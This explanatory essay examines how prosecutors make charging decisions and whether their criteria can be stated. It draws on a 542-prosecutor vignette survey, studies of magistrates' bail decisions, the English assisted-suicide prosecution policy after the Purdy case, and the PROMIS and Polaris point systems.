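An office's criteria are easier to extract when they concern categories of cases, because "we do not charge first-time shoplifters" is far easier to state than a feeling about a person. But prosecutors may not want to state them. Murray reports that research going back more than a century has found prosecutors dropping many cases for reasons other than weak proof, such as sympathy for a first offender, repayment of the victim or a law out of step with local opinion. In Southern County's person and property cases, prosecutors gave "interest of justice", the entry that comes closest to such reasons, for 5.4 percent of the charges they rejected at screening. Either that office was unusual, or its prosecutors recorded some of the charges they rejected for such reasons as having insufficient evidence.

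## Do prosecutors agree on the same case, and can they say why?

Two prosecutors may treat two shoplifters differently simply because the shoplifters differ. A vignette study rules out this explanation by giving every prosecutor the same hypothetical case. Frederick and Stemen's vignette study covered a single county, but in a larger survey, prosecutors across the United States were given one case and asked to explain their answers.

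### One case, 542 prosecutors

In 2017 and 2018 the law professors Christopher Robertson, Shima Baradaran Baughman and Megan Wright emailed a survey invitation to 4,484 state and local prosecutors from one or two states in each of nine census divisions. *Dimensions of Prosecutor Decisions* (Wright, Cain and Baughman 2024) reports that 542 completed the survey. These respondents had been prosecutors for 12.5 years on average, and almost a quarter headed their offices.

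Each participant read two police reports about a 29-year-old man at a train station. His girlfriend had left him that afternoon, he had been drinking, and he had no money for the fare. He begged, shouted obscenities and banged on the turnstiles with the handle end of a knife. He held the knife at his side while he grabbed the arm of a woman who had refused him money. Nobody was hurt, though most people there were frightened, and he gave up the knife when an officer told him to. He had no criminal record. All participants chose from the same list of offences and penalties, so differences between state laws cannot explain their answers.

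The researchers deliberately chose a borderline case. Inquest's *Cracking the Black Box* explains that shouting and cursing in public are generally legal and that nothing in the reports made the knife unlawful, but that the facts could support a misdemeanour or a felony assault charge. Prosecutors therefore probably differ less on a typical case than they did on this one.

The table gives the main results from Wright and colleagues. The last column, calculated from those results, is the probability that two prosecutors picked at random will differ about an option. If a share *p* of prosecutors choose the option, that probability is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 50 percent.

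| Decision | Prosecutors who chose it (%) | Chance that two prosecutors differ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No charge at all | 3 | 6 |
| Felony charge | 16 | 27 |
| Confinement | 28 | 40 |
| Fine | 42 | 49 |
| Deferred prosecution or suspended sentence | 56 | 49 |

Nearly everyone agreed that the man should face some charge, but they disagreed about how severe the response should be. Southern County's prosecutors had shown the same pattern.

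Reutter reports in *Study Examines the 'Black Box' of Prosecutorial Charging and Plea Bargaining Discretion* that the most common number of charges was two, but one prosecutor chose eleven. One prosecutor wanted a $5,000 fine, while another wanted two years in jail. *Inside the Black Box of Prosecutor Discretion* calls this "wild heterogeneity". That phrase describes the extremes better than the typical response, since over 70 percent of prosecutors sought no confinement and 84 percent sought no felony charge.

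Some of the disagreement over charges may also be about tactics. Seventy-one prosecutors mentioned plea negotiation in their explanations. One said he tends to overcharge because he can dismiss charges later but can't add them. Another would have filed a felony charge and offered to reduce it to a misdemeanour so that the man would accept treatment for substance abuse. Two prosecutors who file different charges may therefore expect the same final result. An AI system trained only on the charges filed could treat a charge chosen for bargaining as a judgment of how serious the offence was.

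Some of the spread may also reflect local norms rather than noise, because the participants came from many offices. The share who charged a felony varied by region and was highest in the South Atlantic states. Every participant from the West South Central states wanted a fine, but there were only about five of them. A prosecutor who follows a strict local norm, or one of the informal exemptions that Murray describes, may look like an outlier in a national sample. To estimate the noise that a single office would pass on to an AI system, researchers would need to have many prosecutors from that office judge the same files.

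### Race, class and guidelines

In the same survey, Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019, *Race and Class*) randomly assigned prosecutors one of five versions of the police reports. Four versions described the man as black or white and as an accountant or a fast-food worker, and the fifth left out his race and job. Among the 467 prosecutors in this analysis, neither race nor class had a detectable effect on felony charges, fines or imprisonment.

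Most earlier research had suggested the opposite. *Prosecutors' race, class bias may not drive criminal justice disparities* (2020), a University of Arizona news release, mentions a 1993 study in which Los Angeles prosecutors were 1.59 times more likely to fully prosecute black defendants than white ones on crack cocaine charges. But researchers studying real cases have trouble measuring how serious the conduct was and how strong the evidence was, and either could differ between groups. An experiment avoids this problem by holding the facts constant.

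The experiment found no significant difference by race, but it could easily have missed a small one. If the five groups were equal in size, roughly 187 prosecutors read about a black suspect and the same number about a white one. With groups that small, a gap in felony charges would have to reach roughly seven percentage points to be statistically significant. Robertson also suggested that prosecutors, who had been under scrutiny for some time, were working hard to avoid bias.

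Prosecutors who lean in opposite directions can also produce an average of zero. In *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline*, Shaffer (2023) argues that some prosecutors offset racial disparities from earlier in a case, so hiding race from all prosecutors could make disparities worse. The train station survey could not detect which way individual prosecutors leaned because each saw only one version of the suspect.

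Fewer than one in ten participants had mandatory guidelines for charging. In the survey, 45.9 percent said they had no internal guidelines, and another 45.4 percent had guidelines that they did not have to follow. Many of those with guidelines said these were unwritten or confidential. About 72 percent said that line prosecutors in their offices made charging and plea decisions alone.

Prosecutors with guidelines favoured similar outcomes to those without. Guidelines may still be useful, because the survey supplied its own charges and penalties, and prosecutors may have relied on these instead of their office's rules. Reutter also reports that most offices gave no specific guidance on severity.

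### Which reasons went with which decisions

Wright and colleagues coded the prosecutors' written explanations and looked for links to their decisions. They used correspondence analysis, a way of finding patterns in a large table of counts. Each row was either a reason, such as "mentioned the weapon", or a characteristic of the prosecutor or office, such as "works in a small office". Each column was one of five outcomes.

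The method measures how far the table departs from one in which reasons and outcomes are unrelated. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the share of all entries that fall in row *i* and column *j*, and let *r*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ be the shares in the whole row and the whole column. With no association, *p*ᵢⱼ would equal *r*ᵢ*c*ⱼ. The total departure, called inertia, is the sum over all cells of (*p*ᵢⱼ − *r*ᵢ*c*ⱼ)² / (*r*ᵢ*c*ⱼ). The method then finds the few dimensions that capture most of the inertia and plots rows and columns on them, so reasons appear near the outcomes they tend to accompany.

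The first dimension captured 59 percent of the inertia and ran from confinement to alternatives such as counselling and community service. The second captured almost 25 percent and ran from deferred prosecution to a felony charge. Inertia is a measure of the association between reasons and outcomes, which could be weak, so these percentages don't measure how accurately anyone could predict the decisions.

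The next table shows how often prosecutors who chose each outcome mentioned particular facts or aims, in percent. One prosecutor could choose several outcomes.

| Mentioned | Confinement | Felony charge | Deferred or suspended | Alternative sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criminal record | 50 | 68 | 69 | 64 |
| Nobody injured | 29 | 15 | 38 | 32 |
| Weapon | 59 | 52 | 34 | 33 |
| Fear or threat | 56 | 44 | 26 | 27 |
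| Mental health | 23 | 31 | 27 | 50 |
| Teaching a lesson | 30 | 19 | 13 | 15 |

Prosecutors who wanted confinement tended to mention the knife, the fear it caused and the value of teaching the defendant a lesson, while those who wanted alternatives tended to mention mental health. But Wright and colleagues found that no reason prosecutors gave, and no characteristic of the prosecutors or their offices, was strongly associated with charging a felony, the decision with perhaps the worst consequences for the defendant.

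Their percentages suggest that experience may be an exception. Of those who charged a felony, 68 percent had ten or fewer years' experience, compared with 53 percent of the whole sample. This implies that roughly 21 percent of the less experienced prosecutors charged a felony, compared with 11 percent of the others. The difference would fit the accounts of combative young prosecutors that Ronald Wright and Kay Levine collected, but it was picked out of about twenty comparisons and may be due to chance. Correspondence analysis is useful for suggesting hypotheses rather than testing them, and it can miss a simple difference or suggest a false one.

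The reasons prosecutors gave also explain their decisions less than they seem to. Prosecutors who charged a felony mentioned the man's clean record about as often as those who wanted to defer prosecution. One participant who recommended two weeks in jail cited the clean record as a reason to give the man "a taste of jail". Wright and colleagues observe that prosecutors tended to emphasise or ignore injury in ways that supported their recommendations. Those who chose leniency pointed out that nobody was hurt, those who chose confinement stressed the victim's fear, and those who charged a felony seldom mentioned the lack of injury.

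The prosecutors may have weighed the same facts differently and so reached different decisions, or they may have decided first and then picked the facts that fitted. The survey cannot show which, because each prosecutor made one decision and explained it once. Participants could skip the explanations, so someone who didn't mention mental health may still have thought about it. Only 12 percent of those invited took part, and the survey covered a single minor crime, so the percentages may not hold for other prosecutors or cases.

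### Recovering the weights from the decisions

Psychologists have a method for comparing people's reasons with their decisions, called policy capturing or judgement analysis. It requires many decisions from the same person. Suppose a prosecutor reads 60 shoplifting files that differ in the value of the goods, the suspect's age and record, and whether the store got its goods back. She rates how strongly she favours a charge in each. The researcher codes the facts as numbers and fits a regression:

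*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *e*

Here *y* is her rating, each *x* is a fact about the case, each *b* is the weight she appears to give that fact, and *e* is whatever the equation fails to predict. For yes-or-no decisions, logistic regression does the same job. The researcher also asks her how much each fact matters to her, and compares her answers with the weights. (Others have used such equations to replace the person, but the aim here is only to describe her.)

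The comparison can go wrong. If suspects with long records also steal more expensive goods, the regression can't easily separate the effects of these two facts on the prosecutor's decisions. If every file involves a first offender, the regression can't measure how much weight she gives a clean record, even if it would be decisive in a more varied set of cases.

Mandeep Dhami used this method on English magistrates, most of whom are unpaid volunteers without legal qualifications. Magistrates decide whether a defendant goes free on bail, with or without conditions, or waits in custody. In *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001), individual magistrates decided hypothetical cases, and observers recorded decisions in real hearings. Simple models that based each decision on one fact predicted the decisions better than models that weighed all the facts.

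*A Multi-disciplinary and Comparative Approach to Evaluating Pre-trial Detention Decisions* (Dhami and van den Brink, 2022) summarises a comparison, published by Dhami and Peter Ayton, between the magistrates' own accounts and models that predicted their decisions. The magistrates ranked the factors named in bail law as more influential than "extra-legal" ones, but in the models, the order was reversed.

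Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, studied real bail decisions in two courts. The best model was again a simple one, the Matching Heuristic. It checks a short list of facts in a fixed order and predicts a punitive decision as soon as one of them points that way. If none does, it predicts a lenient decision. The facts that mattered were the earlier decisions of the police, the prosecution and the previous bench of magistrates. Dhami called relying on earlier decisions "passing the buck", and found that those decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case.

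That finding suggests that a hearing meant to check prosecutors' judgement may largely have repeated it. But it doesn't show how the magistrates reasoned. A prosecutor's request may reflect facts that the observers couldn't record, in which case magistrates who followed it were using those facts indirectly.

The evidence for the checklist is also disputed. Arndt Bröder objected that the comparison was unfair because the Matching Heuristic had an extra adjustable setting. *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (Leiser and Schatzberg, 2008) took this into account in a study of 639 cases decided by two Israeli traffic judges, and did not reproduce Dhami's result. The heuristic used only a fraction of the facts and fitted the decisions nearly as well as a weighted model. Because two such different models fitted almost equally well, a good fit is weak evidence of how the judges actually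 think. Leiser and Schatzberg wanted to compare the models with the judges' own accounts, but both judges declined to discuss how they decided.

*An Analysis of the Sentencing System* (1982), by Vladimir Konečni and Ebbe Ebbesen, found a similar gap in felony sentencing in San Diego. Judges there described sentencing as a complex weighing of many features of the crime and the offender. In the court records, four facts accounted for most of the predictable variation: the type of crime, the offender's prior record, whether the offender had been in custody before conviction, and the probation officer's recommendation. The judges usually followed that recommendation, which largely depended on the other three facts, so, as in Dhami's courts, they seem mostly to have endorsed someone else's judgement rather than made the individual one they described.

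*On getting inside the judge's mind* (Dhami and Belton, 2017) lists objections that critics could raise to research on judges' decisions, including that it uses hypothetical cases, pools the decisions of many judges, or relies on statistical models that do not resemble thinking. The first objection does not apply to studies that use real hearings or court records. The second is stronger, because a model of a whole court may not describe any one judge in it.

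### Why stated reasons go wrong

The best-known explanation for such gaps comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the experimenters asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

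Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the process that produced their judgement. When asked for a reason, people give a plausible one based on shared beliefs about what usually causes such judgements. Part of their evidence was that outsiders who only heard a description of a situation often guessed the same causes that participants had reported. A prosecutor who says "insufficient evidence" may likewise be sincerely giving the reason a prosecutor is supposed to have, whether or not it produced the decision.

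Their conclusion may be too broad. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report what they are attending to if they think aloud while doing a task, and that reports go wrong mainly when people reconstruct their thinking later. An office that wants its prosecutors' criteria would therefore do better to have them think aloud while they read a file than to ask them the following week.

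Dhami and van den Brink give three reasons why a decision-maker's account of her decisions may be wrong. She may be unable to observe her own thinking, lack the words for it, or prefer not to disclose it. The criterion would be tacit in the first two cases and concealed in the third. All three produce the same gap between what she says and what the regression shows, so policy capturing can show that her stated criterion is wrong but not why.

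### Can an expert be reliable without being articulate?

A prosecutor could reply that chess masters and experienced nurses also make good judgements they cannot fully explain, and that this does not mean they are guessing. Daniel Kahneman, who had long documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied the intuitions of firefighters and other experts, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that such judgements can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

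In one of their examples, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot infections in premature babies before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how. Researchers then took them through specific cases in detail and identified the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The blood tests confirmed that the nurses' knowledge was real, and much of it could be put into words.

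Charging decisions only partly meet the two conditions. The question "Can I prove the case?" is more likely to meet them, because local judges and juries are somewhat predictable and a prosecutor who misjudges a witness may see the case collapse. But few cases reach trial, and those that do may take months. In the national survey, 57 percent of respondents said that the prosecutor who charges a case also prosecutes it, so in many other offices the prosecutor who made the charging decision may never hear how the case turned out. Feedback is also one-sided, because a prosecutor can eventually learn that a case she charged was weak but never finds out that a case she declined would have ended in a conviction.

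For "Should I prove the case?", the conditions hardly hold. Suppose the prosecutor diverts the young woman with the jacket, and the woman is not arrested again. She may have needed the programme, or she might not have stolen again anyway. Leiser and Schatzberg point out that traffic judges get no feedback on their sentences, and would lack a clear standard for judging them even if they did. *Prosecutorial Guidelines* describes Foss, a prosecutor with no training in assessing risk, who improvised a diversion for a young man and admitted he did not know whether it would work. Ronald Wright (2017), in *Prosecutor institutions and incentives*, describes the general problem as prosecutors flying blind and flying solo, and recommends giving them better information and more people to consult.

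Prosecutors get quick feedback from supervisors, judges, police officers and colleagues at roundtables, which can teach them very well what their office will accept. An experienced prosecutor's instinct may therefore match her office's norms closely but poorly predict which suspects will reoffend.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone's instinct is reliable. In Dhami's research, all the magistrates were highly confident in their decisions, but most were somewhat inconsistent and all sometimes decided differently from the majority.

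### Separating tacit criteria from noise

The simplest test for noise is to give the same person the same file twice, mixed in with others so that she does not recognise it. Dhami and van den Brink report that English magistrates tested this way scored between 0.60 and 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of consistency that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For a magistrate who chose equally often between two outcomes, a kappa of 0.65 would mean changing her mind on about one case in six, soon after first deciding it. No criterion, stated or unstated, can explain those changes, and they limit how well any model can predict her decisions.

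The next step is to compare people. Social judgement theory, the tradition behind Dhami's work, has a formula for this called the lens model equation. When two prosecutors rate the same set of files, the correlation *r* between their ratings is

*r* = *G* *R*₁ *R*₂ + *C* √(1 − *R*₁²) √(1 − *R*₂²)

*R*₁ and *R*₂ measure how closely each prosecutor's ratings follow her own regression equation. *G* is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, and measures how similar the prosecutors' policies are on the facts the researcher coded. *C* is the correlation between the parts of their ratings that the equations don't predict.

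Suppose two prosecutors have identical policies, so *G* is 1, but each follows hers imperfectly, with an *R* of 0.8. If *C* is 0, their ratings correlate at only 0.64. They are applying the same values inconsistently, but an observer might think they disagree about values. A checklist might help, but discussing their principles would not.

If *C* is 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.82. The two prosecutors now depart from their equations in the same direction on the same files, which suggests that they share a tacit criterion the researcher did not code. The researcher can then go through the files with the largest shared departures with the prosecutors, as the researchers did with the nurses. If a prosecutor says, "Oh, those are the ones where the store has had trouble with that guard," the criterion was merely unrecorded, and the office can write it down.

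Comparing different prosecutors also reveals personal policies, which giving one prosecutor the same file twice cannot do. The Southern County prosecutor with the school bus rule, for example, would probably have made the same decision both times.

The train station survey shows that prosecutors differ, but because each prosecutor judged one file once, it cannot show how much of the difference comes from office norms, personal policies or inconsistency. Past case records have a related weakness. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* describes American asylum judges whose decisions were hard to predict from information available early in a case. These judges held more hearing sessions per case than judges who rarely granted asylum, so instead of deciding at random, they may have been responding to what they heard in those sessions, which the early data could not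 include.

Invented files can also make a real tacit criterion look like noise. An experienced prosecutor may rely on how a suspect sounds on video, which a two-page summary leaves out. A concealed criterion may also be mistaken for a tacit one, because prosecutors who all distrust the same police officer, or who share a prejudice they would never admit to, will depart from their equations together too.

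## What happens when an office writes its criteria down?

American offices offer little evidence of what written criteria do, because few have mandatory charging guidelines. A well-documented example comes from England and Wales, where in 2009 the United Kingdom's highest court ordered the chief prosecutor to publish the factors behind one kind of decision.

### Debbie Purdy's question

Debbie Purdy had progressive multiple sclerosis. She expected that she would one day want to end her life in Switzerland, where assisted suicide is legal. By then she would need her husband, Omar Puente, to help her travel there. Suicide is not a crime in England and Wales, but under section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961 anyone who helps someone else commit it faces up to 14 years in prison. A prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the Crown Prosecution Service.

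Purdy wanted to know what the Director would consider in deciding whether to prosecute her husband, and the Director declined to say. The judgment in *R (Purdy) v Director of Public Prosecutions* (House of Lords, 2009) explains why the answer mattered to her. If the risk of prosecution was low, she could wait until the last moment and travel with her husband, but if it was high, she would have to go alone while she still could, and so die earlier than she wished. She did not ask for immunity, which her barrister accepted only Parliament could give.

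Purdy could see from past decisions that prosecution was rare, but not what would lead to one. By the time of the hearing, there had been 115 known cases of people travelling abroad for this purpose, and no helper had been prosecuted. Only eight of the cases had reached the Director, who found too little evidence in six and decided in the other two that a prosecution was not in the public interest. He published his reasons in only one, the case of Daniel James, a young man with a serious spinal injury whose parents and a family friend had helped him travel.

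### Why the general code was not enough

Her argument rested on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows a public authority to interfere with it only "in accordance with the law". Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, said this meant that the interference must have a basis in domestic law, that people must be able to find the law and foresee the consequences of their actions under it, and that officials must not apply it arbitrarily.

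The Suicide Act was clear about what was criminal, but the Director had discretion over whom to prosecute, and it was uncertain how he would use it. Hope held that the Code for Crown Prosecutors, the published guidance for all offences, counted as part of "the law" for this purpose, so it had to be clear enough for Purdy to foresee how the Director would use that discretion.

Prosecutors applying the Code first ask whether there is enough evidence and then whether a prosecution is in the public interest. These questions are similar to the "can I" and "should I" questions of the American prosecutors in the Vera study. On the public interest, the Code listed 17 common factors in favour of prosecution and nine against. In the James case, the Director set aside 17 of these 26 factors as not really applying, and Hope thought very few of the others gave any real help. The Director relied instead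 on facts the Code did not mention, such as that the parents had tried relentlessly to change their son's mind and gained nothing from his death.

The Director's barrister replied that the published James decision now filled the gap, and that going further could narrow the Director's discretion. Hope answered that the reasons in that decision were specific to its facts. A relative who inherited something under the will might be just as unsuitable for prosecution as the James family, but the decision did not show how the Director would treat that relative.

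All five judges agreed that the Director must publish a policy for this offence, listing the facts and circumstances he would consider. They left the choice of factors to him. One of them, Lord Brown, later said in a 2014 debate that it "may be doubted" whether the court was strictly entitled to order this, though he was very glad that it had (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Assisted Suicide*, 2014).

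The ruling is narrow. Hope expected the general Code to be enough for most offences, and Purdy won because the threat of prosecution affected how she could spend the end of her life. A shoplifter has no comparable right at stake and could not use the case to demand a published diversion policy.

### Twenty-two factors and no weights

The Director, Keir Starmer, issued an interim policy in September 2009 and received more than 5,000 responses to a public consultation, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Consultation on public interest guidance for suicide pact and 'mercy killing' type cases*. One draft factor concerned helpers who were the spouse, partner or close relative of the person who died. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales objected that the law should not presume that such relationships are supportive, because violence often happens within families. The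 final version omits this factor.

That version, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Policy for Prosecutors in Respect of Cases of Encouraging or Assisting Suicide* (2010), lists 16 factors that make a prosecution more likely. They include that the person who died was under 18, had not reached a settled and informed decision, or was physically able to do without the help. Others concern the helper, who may have applied pressure, taken payment or helped several people who did not know one another. Six factors make a prosecution less likely:

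- The person had reached a voluntary, clear, settled and informed decision.
- The helper acted wholly out of compassion.
- The help was only minor.
- The helper had tried to talk the person out of it.
- The helper gave the help reluctantly, in the face of a determined wish.
- The helper reported the death and fully assisted the police.

No factor refers to the person's illness or other reasons for wanting to die, although Baroness Hale had hoped in *Purdy* that the Director would give these reasons some attention.

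Prosecutors must decide how important each factor is in the circumstances of the case, rather than simply count the factors on each side, and a single factor may outweigh several others. The lists do not include every relevant factor. A prosecution will usually take place unless the prosecutor is sure that the factors against it outweigh those in favour.

The Director published the factors and whether each counts for or against prosecution, but not their weights, in the sense used in Dhami's judgement analysis of magistrates. He also ruled out fixed weights because a factor's importance can change from case to case.

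Suppose a man helps his sister travel to Switzerland for an assisted death. She has made a settled decision, and he acts out of compassion, tries to dissuade her and reports her death to the police. But some years earlier he helped a friend, whom his sister never met, do the same. Four factors count against prosecuting him and one counts in favour, and neither he nor his lawyer could work out from the policy whether he would be prosecuted. A table that gave the answer for every case would be enormous, because 22 factors that may each be present or absent give 2²², or about 4.2 million, combinations. Many of these are impossible, but the figure also doesn't reflect how strongly each factor is present.

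### When the text and its author disagreed

A man known as Martin, almost completely paralysed by a stroke, found a gap in the policy. He wanted a professional to help him end his life in Switzerland, because his wife could not give the physical help he needed. One of the 16 factors in favour of prosecution was that the helper acted as a doctor, nurse or professional carer. The Court of Appeal imagined a case in which this was the only factor in favour and all six factors against were present. It held that the policy was not clear enough, because a carer could not tell from it how likely prosecution was.

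The UK Supreme Court, which had replaced the House of Lords as the highest court, unanimously reversed that decision. The press summary of its judgment in *R (on the application of Nicklinson and another) v Ministry of Justice* (2014) describes the need to vary the weight of factors from case to case as a "constitutionally necessary" feature of prosecution in the public interest.

Lord Sumption gave two reasons for not demanding more precision. The practical reason was that guidelines cannot give much assurance when the factors and their combinations vary too widely to predict. The constitutional reason was that Parliament makes the criminal law and a prosecutor has no power to suspend it. He said a sufficiently full and precise policy would become "a charter of exemptions" for people planning to break the law.

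The case also showed that the policy did not express what the Director thought. Lord Judge, who had disagreed with the rest of the Court of Appeal on this point, read the factor about professionals as covering only people with existing influence over the person who died. On that reading, an outside carer who simply stood in for a loving spouse would be most unlikely to be prosecuted. Lord Neuberger, the UK Supreme Court's president, did not think anyone could get this reading from the text. Yet the Director's barrister told the court that the Director, by then Alison Saunders, held the same view as Lord Judge.

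Saunders amended the policy in October 2014, according to the Attorney General's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Attorney General*. The factor now applies only if the person who died was in the professional's care. Christian Today's *Director of Public Prosecutions has made assisted suicide easier, campaigners claim* reports that campaigners thought she had loosened the rule, while the prosecution service said she had only clarified it. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the new wording was more lenient than the old but matched what the Director had already told the court.

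### Did the policy change any decisions?

Nicholas Kazaz, in *After the final act*, welcomed the policy but thought it unlikely to fundamentally change how prosecutors treated suspects. Later figures are consistent with his prediction. Police referred 209 cases to the Crown Prosecution Service between April 2009 and March 2026, according to its *Assisted Suicide* (2026). Prosecutors did not proceed with 131 of them, and the police withdrew 42. Six ended in a successful prosecution and two in an acquittal, while eight went forward as homicide or other serious crime.

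Prosecutors may have dropped many of the 131 cases for lack of evidence instead of on public interest grounds, so the figures are inconclusive. The policy may also have mattered most to people who aren't counted in them, such as a wife who delayed her journey because she no longer feared for her husband.

The policy remains in force because Parliament has not changed the offence. On 11 September 2026 the House of Commons voted 286 to 270 against a bill that would have let terminally ill adults apply for an assisted death with the approval of two doctors and an expert panel (Associated Press, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales*, 2026). The Crown Prosecution Service has also extended its approach to "mercy killings" and suicide pacts, where the helper's act causes the death. Its guidance for those cases lists 13 factors in favour of prosecution, and prosecutors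 again decide how important each one is.

### PROMIS: points for priority

Prosecutors in Washington, D.C., had tried numerical weights much earlier. The federal prosecutor's office there also handles local crime, and by about 1970 it had so many cases that different lawyers dealt with different stages of each one. *Prosecutor's Management and Information System (PROMIS), New Orleans, 1979*, which describes data from a later user of the system, compares this to an assembly line. Because no lawyer followed a case from start to finish, a serious case could easily reach trial with no more preparation than a trivial one.

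PROMIS, the Prosecutor's Management Information System, was meant to prevent this. It began operating in January 1971, according to *Uniform Case Evaluation and Rating* (1976), a briefing paper from INSLAW, the institute that promoted the system. It gave each case a score for the gravity of the crime and, as INSLAW's *Prosecutor's Management Information System (Promis) Data, 1974-1975* (1984) shows, another for the defendant's past record.

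The gravity score came from a scale that the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang published in 1964. On the original scale, stealing property worth between $10 and $250 scores 2 points, so the theft of the $90 jacket would score 2. Threatening the guard with a gun would add 4 points, and injuring the guard badly enough to require a hospital stay would add another 7. The robbery would then score 13, half of the 26 points for a killing.

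The office used these scores to pick out important cases for a special unit to prepare carefully before trial, not to decide whether to charge anyone. Even for this purpose, the lawyers did not rely on them much. For most of the first two years, staff chose the cases by hand and used the computer's selection as a back-up. The office eventually stopped the automatic selection. The lawyers may have distrusted the scores, or they may have been able to recognise an important case without help.

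The rest of the system was widely adopted. At least 91 jurisdictions had installed PROMIS or were installing it, including New Orleans, where Harry Connick's office later produced the records that Miller and Wright studied. PROMIS also stored the reasons for decisions, so a manager could look up why cases had failed.

Sellin and Wolfgang had built the scale to measure juvenile delinquency, using ratings of offences by judges, police officers and students. It did not record how prosecutors thought, so the lawyers in an office that adopted the scores had little reason to feel bound by them.

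### Polaris: points for punishment

The Dutch prosecution service went further and, from 1999, assigned points to common offences in its Polaris guidelines. A program called BOS, a Dutch abbreviation for "decision support system", calculated the total. Prosecutors used it as a guide when deciding whether to offer an out-of-court settlement and what penalty to seek.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft starts at 20 points and a recent conviction for a similar offence raises the total by half. A first offender gets 20 points and a repeat offender 30, and the guidelines convert those totals into a fine, hours of community service or days in custody. Two prosecutors in different cities who enter the same facts get the same result. Unlike the English policy, such a system contains weights as well as factors, so anyone who thinks a previous conviction should count for less can point to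 the number they would change.

Prosecutors could depart from the result in special circumstances, so a person still had to judge which circumstances were special. In 2015 the service replaced the points system with simpler guidelines that left more room to fit the response to the offender, the victim and the neighbourhood. The change suggests that flexibility had come to seem more valuable than agreement between offices, which the points were good at producing, but it doesn't show that the weights were wrong.

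### The case for writing criteria down

The administrative law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis made the best-known general argument for written criteria in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). Davis accepted that officials need discretion but thought they had far too much, and wanted them to limit it by publishing their own rules. Written rules should make decisions more consistent, tell people in advance how officials will treat them, and let others find and correct mistakes.

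The English experience supports the arguments about notice and correction. Purdy needed notice to plan the rest of her life. The bishops could object to the factor about relatives only because it was in a published draft, and the gap between the Director's view and her policy became known only because Martin's lawyers had a text to challenge. The evidence on consistency is weaker, because a small specialist division in London handles all the English cases, which might make decisions more consistent even without a policy.

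Davis also argued that officials who say they cannot yet state a general rule can publish a hypothetical case and explain how they would decide it, leaving other cases open. A supervisor who cannot define minor theft could still announce that she would divert the young woman with the jacket and explain why.

### The case against

The English policy largely avoids two problems often attributed to written rules, which are that they are too rigid and that they lead prosecutors to overlook what is unusual about a defendant. It does so only by leaving out how much weight each criterion should get.

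Offenders can also exploit published criteria. Care Not Killing (2022), which campaigns against assisted dying, objected to the guidance on mercy killings because it would tell suspects what they needed for a defence. The danger is greatest where a suspect can easily arrange or invent the relevant fact. A thief can stay under a value threshold by choosing a $95 jacket over a $105 one, and a helper can claim to have tried to talk someone out of suicide when the only other witness is dead. To deal with this, the assisted-suicide policy requires prosecutors to look for independent evidence and, if they still doubt the suspect's account, to treat the factor it was meant to support as unproven.

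Written policies differ in kind, though arguments of this sort often treat them as a single thing. *The Nuances of Prosecutorial Nonenforcement* (Parsh and Hessick, 2025) classifies decisions not to enforce a law by method, reason and decision-maker. The reasons are weak evidence, other circumstances of the case, scarce resources and policy. The decision-makers are line prosecutors, supervisors and the head of the office. The table illustrates the methods of nonenforcement with invented shoplifting examples.

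| Method | Shoplifting example |
|---|---|
| Case-by-case decision | A prosecutor drops one case because the suspect has just lost her job |
| Enforcement priority | The office puts organised theft ahead of single thefts |
| Presumption against enforcement | Prosecutors divert first offenders unless there is a good reason to charge |
| Partial mandatory policy | Prosecutors never charge a first theft under $100 |
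| Complete mandatory policy | Prosecutors never charge shoplifting |

PROMIS is an example of enforcement priorities. The English policy presumes that a case will be prosecuted and lists factors that might justify not prosecuting, which makes it the reverse of a presumption against enforcement. Many objections to rigidity apply to mandatory policies but not to presumptions, because an office can write down a presumption and still allow exceptions.

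Parsh and Hessick also describe four tradeoffs. Treating each defendant individually makes it harder to treat defendants consistently, and neutrality can conflict with justice. Knowledge can conflict with accountability, because the line prosecutor knows the case best but the voters can remove only her boss. Public safety can conflict with transparency, as with the $95 jacket. Writing criteria down usually favours consistency, accountability and transparency. Whether those gains outweigh the losses depends on the content of the policy, and Parsh and Hessick conclude that abstract debate cannot replace assessing the actual decisions.

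### When silence is safer

Some lawmakers have decided that prosecutors should not have blanket policies. A 2023 Texas law treats a policy of refusing to prosecute a class of offence as official misconduct, for which a prosecutor can lose office. That same year, Georgia set up a commission that can discipline or remove prosecutors, and the law covers a stated policy of categorical refusal to prosecute, "written or otherwise".

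The critics behind this approach make a serious argument that the legislature decides what is a crime, so a district attorney who announces that she will never charge shoplifting has in effect repealed the law in her county. Zachary Price argues that the executive has limited authority not to enforce laws, and that states differ in how much of it they give prosecutors. Bruce Green and Rebecca Roiphe argue that reform-minded prosecutors who make broad use of non-enforcement abandon their duty as fiduciaries, people entrusted to act for others. Lord Sumption's warning about a charter of exemptions reflects a similar concern, which applies to leaders of any party. Parsh and Hessick mention President Trump's orders promising not to prosecute companies that service TikTok, despite a federal law banning the app.

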